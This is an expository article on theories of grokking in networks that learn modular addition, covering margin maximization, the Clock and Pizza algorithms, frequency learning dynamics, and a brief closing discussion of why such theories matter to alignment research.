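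When Morwani and colleagues trained networks of the kind the proof describes, the margin approached the calculated maximum. Nearly every neuron used a single frequency, and all the frequencies appeared. They also trained a network outside the proof's assumptions, with ReLU neurons and ordinary L2 regularization. The prediction held only approximately there, as the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of a neuron's input weights, measured by squared strength.

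Single-frequency neurons were already known, which puts their derivation in the first grade, fitting a known result. The size of the margin is a stronger test because the formula for it,

√(2/27) / (√p × (p − 1))

contains no fitted constants. But the researchers chose the activation and the norm to suit the proof. The same method also gave the features for sparse parity and for combining permutations, again with a norm matched to the architecture.

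The theorem cannot settle when a network trained on part of the table will memorize, because a complete table leaves no unseen sums. It shows that waves produce a larger margin than a lookup table, even when the lookup table would answer every question. It also describes only the best solution, not how training reaches it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that wave-based features in general make a compact solution possible, but that this doesn't prove gradient descent finds it quickly.

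### Two ways to add on a circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the second circle-based method found at MIT. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, and call the rotation method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

Both methods place the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds the two angles, while the Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points. On a 12-hour clock face, 3 + 5 and 9 + 11 both give 8. The first midpoint lies toward 4 and the second toward 10, on the same line through the center. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line, so the network can determine the sum from that line.

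This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The logits show the same weakness:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks toward zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. When the modulus is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still produce a weak signal. Networks use several circles with different frequencies to compensate, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and six gave 100%.

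The architecture largely determined which of the two a network learned. The Clock has to multiply the inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute. Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary attention with a fixed pattern that treats all positions alike, and varied the share of ordinary attention from 0 to 1. Among the networks that used circles, those with little ordinary attention learned the Pizza and those with a lot learned the Clock. Wider networks switched to the Clock at a higher share of ordinary attention. They suggest that greater width strengthens the other layers more than it does attention.

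They located the changeover by fitting a line to completed runs, and the explanation came afterwards, so this result also belongs in the first grade. To make a forecast, they would have to predict the changeover at a width outside the fitted range of 32 to 512.

Most networks used neither method in a recognizable form. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated three-dimensional curves.

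All these networks generalize perfectly, so a theory that predicts only that "the generalizing solution wins" is right about every one of them but doesn't identify which algorithm each learns. This also complicates the efficiency comparison, because the Clock and the Pizza may need different norms to produce the same logits. If so, the critical dataset size would depend on which one the network learns.

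### Which frequencies come first

Two later theories follow the training process itself. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe two-layer networks that start from very small weights and train on squared error. At first every neuron is dormant, meaning that its output is too small to affect the loss. Training then repeats two steps:

1. Each dormant neuron turns toward the pattern that best matches the remaining error, and grows at a rate that depends on the match.
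2. When one neuron reaches normal size it becomes active, and the active neurons together reduce the loss as far as they can. The error that is left determines what the dormant neurons turn toward next.

The loss therefore falls in steps, and the network gains a feature at each one.

For modular addition, the researchers represented each number by the same list of p values, shifted by a different number of places. Some frequencies are stronger than others in this list, and the theory predicts that the network learns the strongest first. It also gives a lower limit on the waiting time for each frequency. Other things being equal, this limit is proportional to 1/(strength)³, so it is eight times as long for a frequency half as strong.

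In Kunin and colleagues' example, p is 20 and the list contains three frequencies with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. According to the formula, the loss starts at 6.56 and falls to 1.56, 0.31 and finally 0. A network with 18 neurons learned the frequencies in this order, and its training closely followed a simulation of the theory from the same initial weights. The calculation has no constants to fit, which makes it a harder test than most numerical forecasts in this field. But the network was trained on every pair of numbers, so the experiment could not reveal memorization. The theory also covers only two-layer networks, and Kunin and colleagues note that loss curves in practice don't always have visible steps.

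Most grokking experiments present each number as an arbitrary symbol. All frequencies are then equally strong in the input, so their strength can't determine which one a neuron learns. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the initial weights determine this instead.

Researchers studied two-layer networks that add modulo 23, where each neuron starts with a random mixture of 11 frequencies. Within a neuron, a frequency grows faster the larger it already is and the better its waves in the input and output weights are aligned. Growth is proportional to the cosine of the misalignment, so a misalignment of 60° halves it. Training gradually corrects the misalignment, but a frequency that starts large and well aligned outgrows the others. The researchers prove this for neurons that square their input and start from small weights. In principle,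 someone could predict a neuron's final frequency from its initial weights.

Practical networks rarely use squaring neurons, but the result seems relevant to ReLU networks too. When He and colleagues trained a ReLU network and then replaced ReLU with squaring, without further training, accuracy stayed at 100%.

They also calculated what the trained neurons compute together. Suppose a squaring network with all the frequencies and evenly spread phases adds 3 and 5 modulo 23. Up to a common factor, its logits are 10.5 for the right answer, 4.75 for 6 and 10, which are twice the inputs, and −1 for everything else. The two false peaks arise because the network uses the same weights for both inputs, which makes its output depend on a − b, like the Pizza algorithm's. A small change in architecture changes the computation, even among generalizing networks built from the same waves. The network of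 Morwani and colleagues has separate weights for each input, and in its best solution all the wrong answers have the same logit.

He and colleagues produced grokking by training a network on 75% of the table with weight decay. The network first memorized pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. Its accuracy on the remaining training pairs fell to zero before it memorized them too. Throughout this phase, several frequencies grew in each neuron, and their mixture fitted the training data. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies, and test loss fell.

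If this is right, the memorizing solution in these networks is an unfinished version of the generalizing one, not a separate circuit. But Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer didn't use its final frequencies while memorizing, so whether there are two solutions to compare may depend on the architecture. The explanation of grokking is again of the first grade, since the researchers based it on measurements of runs that had already grokked.

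### Whether toy phenomena need their own theories

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, question the purpose of much of this research. They argue that for many well-known surprises in deep learning, there is little evidence that they occur in real applications. Researchers often explain each one with its own hypothesis, which may be an inefficient way to advance the field. They still consider unusual phenomena useful as settings in which to refine broad theories of how networks learn.

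The evidence on grokking partly supports them. *Omnigrok* needed unusual settings to produce grokking with images and text. A formula for the delay in modular addition is of little use for networks that never show a delay.

In defense of the toy task, Kunin and colleagues cite two studies that found the same wave-like features in larger, pretrained language models doing arithmetic. These studies show that networks trained on the toy task share some of their mechanism with models people use, but they don't test any theory of when the features form. Kunin and colleagues also cite work suggesting that the smooth improvement of large models may be the sum of many small steps. If so, a theory of steps could apply even where no single step is visible.

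The objection is weakest against theories that started from a general principle. Margin maximization was an established idea before anyone applied it to modular addition. The two-step scheme of Kunin and colleagues also reproduces earlier results on linear networks and on a simplified transformer that learns regression in context. In both cases, modular addition is used to test a broader theory, as Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend. Their criticism applies more to delay laws whose constants are measured separately for each architecture.

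### Solutions that nobody listed

A theory that compares listed candidates can't assign any probability to an unlisted one. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, the probabilities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors always add up to 1. But networks have learned solutions that researchers had not listed, such as the hybrid strategy that replaced in-context learning in the character-labeling task, and the Pizza algorithm, which researchers discovered only by examining trained networks.

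A defender can reply that a short list of candidates is enough for some forecasts. Song and Ye chose their two candidates in advance and extrapolated that consistent grokking would disappear at large primes, and it did become rare. But they forecast when the network would become accurate, which can't distinguish between algorithms that reach the right answers at the same time. They also leave aside how compactly an algorithm could describe the task.

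A poor fit by the known candidates can also reveal an unknown one. When Zhong and colleagues examined the isolated circles of their Pizza network, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in the logits and the Pizza formula about 99%. The first figure alone would have been reason to suspect that something was missing. Researchers can apply this kind of check to successive checkpoints during training, but it can detect an unexpected solution only after the network has begun to learn it.

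Margin maximization gives the most complete answer because the proof covers every setting of the weights, which rules out a better solution that someone overlooked. But the proof applies only to one shallow architecture with a special norm and a complete dataset, and nobody has a comparable proof for the transformers in which the Pizza and the hybrid strategy appeared. So far, researchers can rule out unlisted solutions only in networks simple enough to solve on paper. Training might also stop at a solution with a smaller margin.

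### The case for alignment research

For alignment researchers, who try to ensure that AI systems act as their developers intend, an unforeseen solution matters most if it agrees with the expected one during training and differs afterwards. The Clock and the Pizza don't pose this problem, since networks using either one give the right answer to every possible sum. The hybrid strategy is closer to what worries these researchers, because it differed from in-context learning only on sequences unlike those in training.

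The papers make a modest case for such theories. Morwani and colleagues hope that studying the inner workings of networks will make deployment safer and clarify how behavior changes when the inputs change. Zhong and colleagues expect interpretability to help make AI systems safe, but warn that it could also help people build more accurate systems, with the risks those bring.

Kaarel and Dmitry, in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, discuss the efficiency theory directly. Dmitry, who had run experiments with Nina Rimsky, thought that competition between small memorizing circuits and larger, more efficient generalizing ones was largely the right picture for modular addition. He had two main reservations. The first was that many researchers wrongly believe that grokking requires explicit regularization. In most of the architectures he had tried,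 test accuracy rose rapidly before training accuracy passed 50%, often without any regularization. (He uses "grokking" for any rapid rise of this kind, even if the network hasn't memorized first.)

His second reservation, which matters more for forecasting, is that the optimizer and learning rate affected which solution the network reached as well as how fast it got there. With small steps, or with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, networks were more likely to remain stuck in a memorizing solution, even when the researchers lengthened training to compensate. He suspected that large steps make narrow memorizing solutions unstable, but couldn't rule out that the stuck networks would have generalized after an enormously long time. Either way, a forecast based on efficiency alone could be wrong about a network trained for a realistic length of time.

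Kaarel found the efficiency explanation attractive but was unsure how several circuits could exist more or less independently in one network. The character-labeling experiments have since supported that doubt, because the two strategies shared a layer and one helped the other to form.

A reader of the dialogue connected the subject to a central alignment question, whether and when to expect training to produce agents. Kaarel and Dmitry left the value of the work open. They listed topics for a second conversation, including possible problems with dividing larger networks into memorizing and generalizing circuits, and whether the theory is related to abilities that emerge suddenly in language models. They also asked whether people concerned about alignment should work on such theories or leave them to academic researchers.
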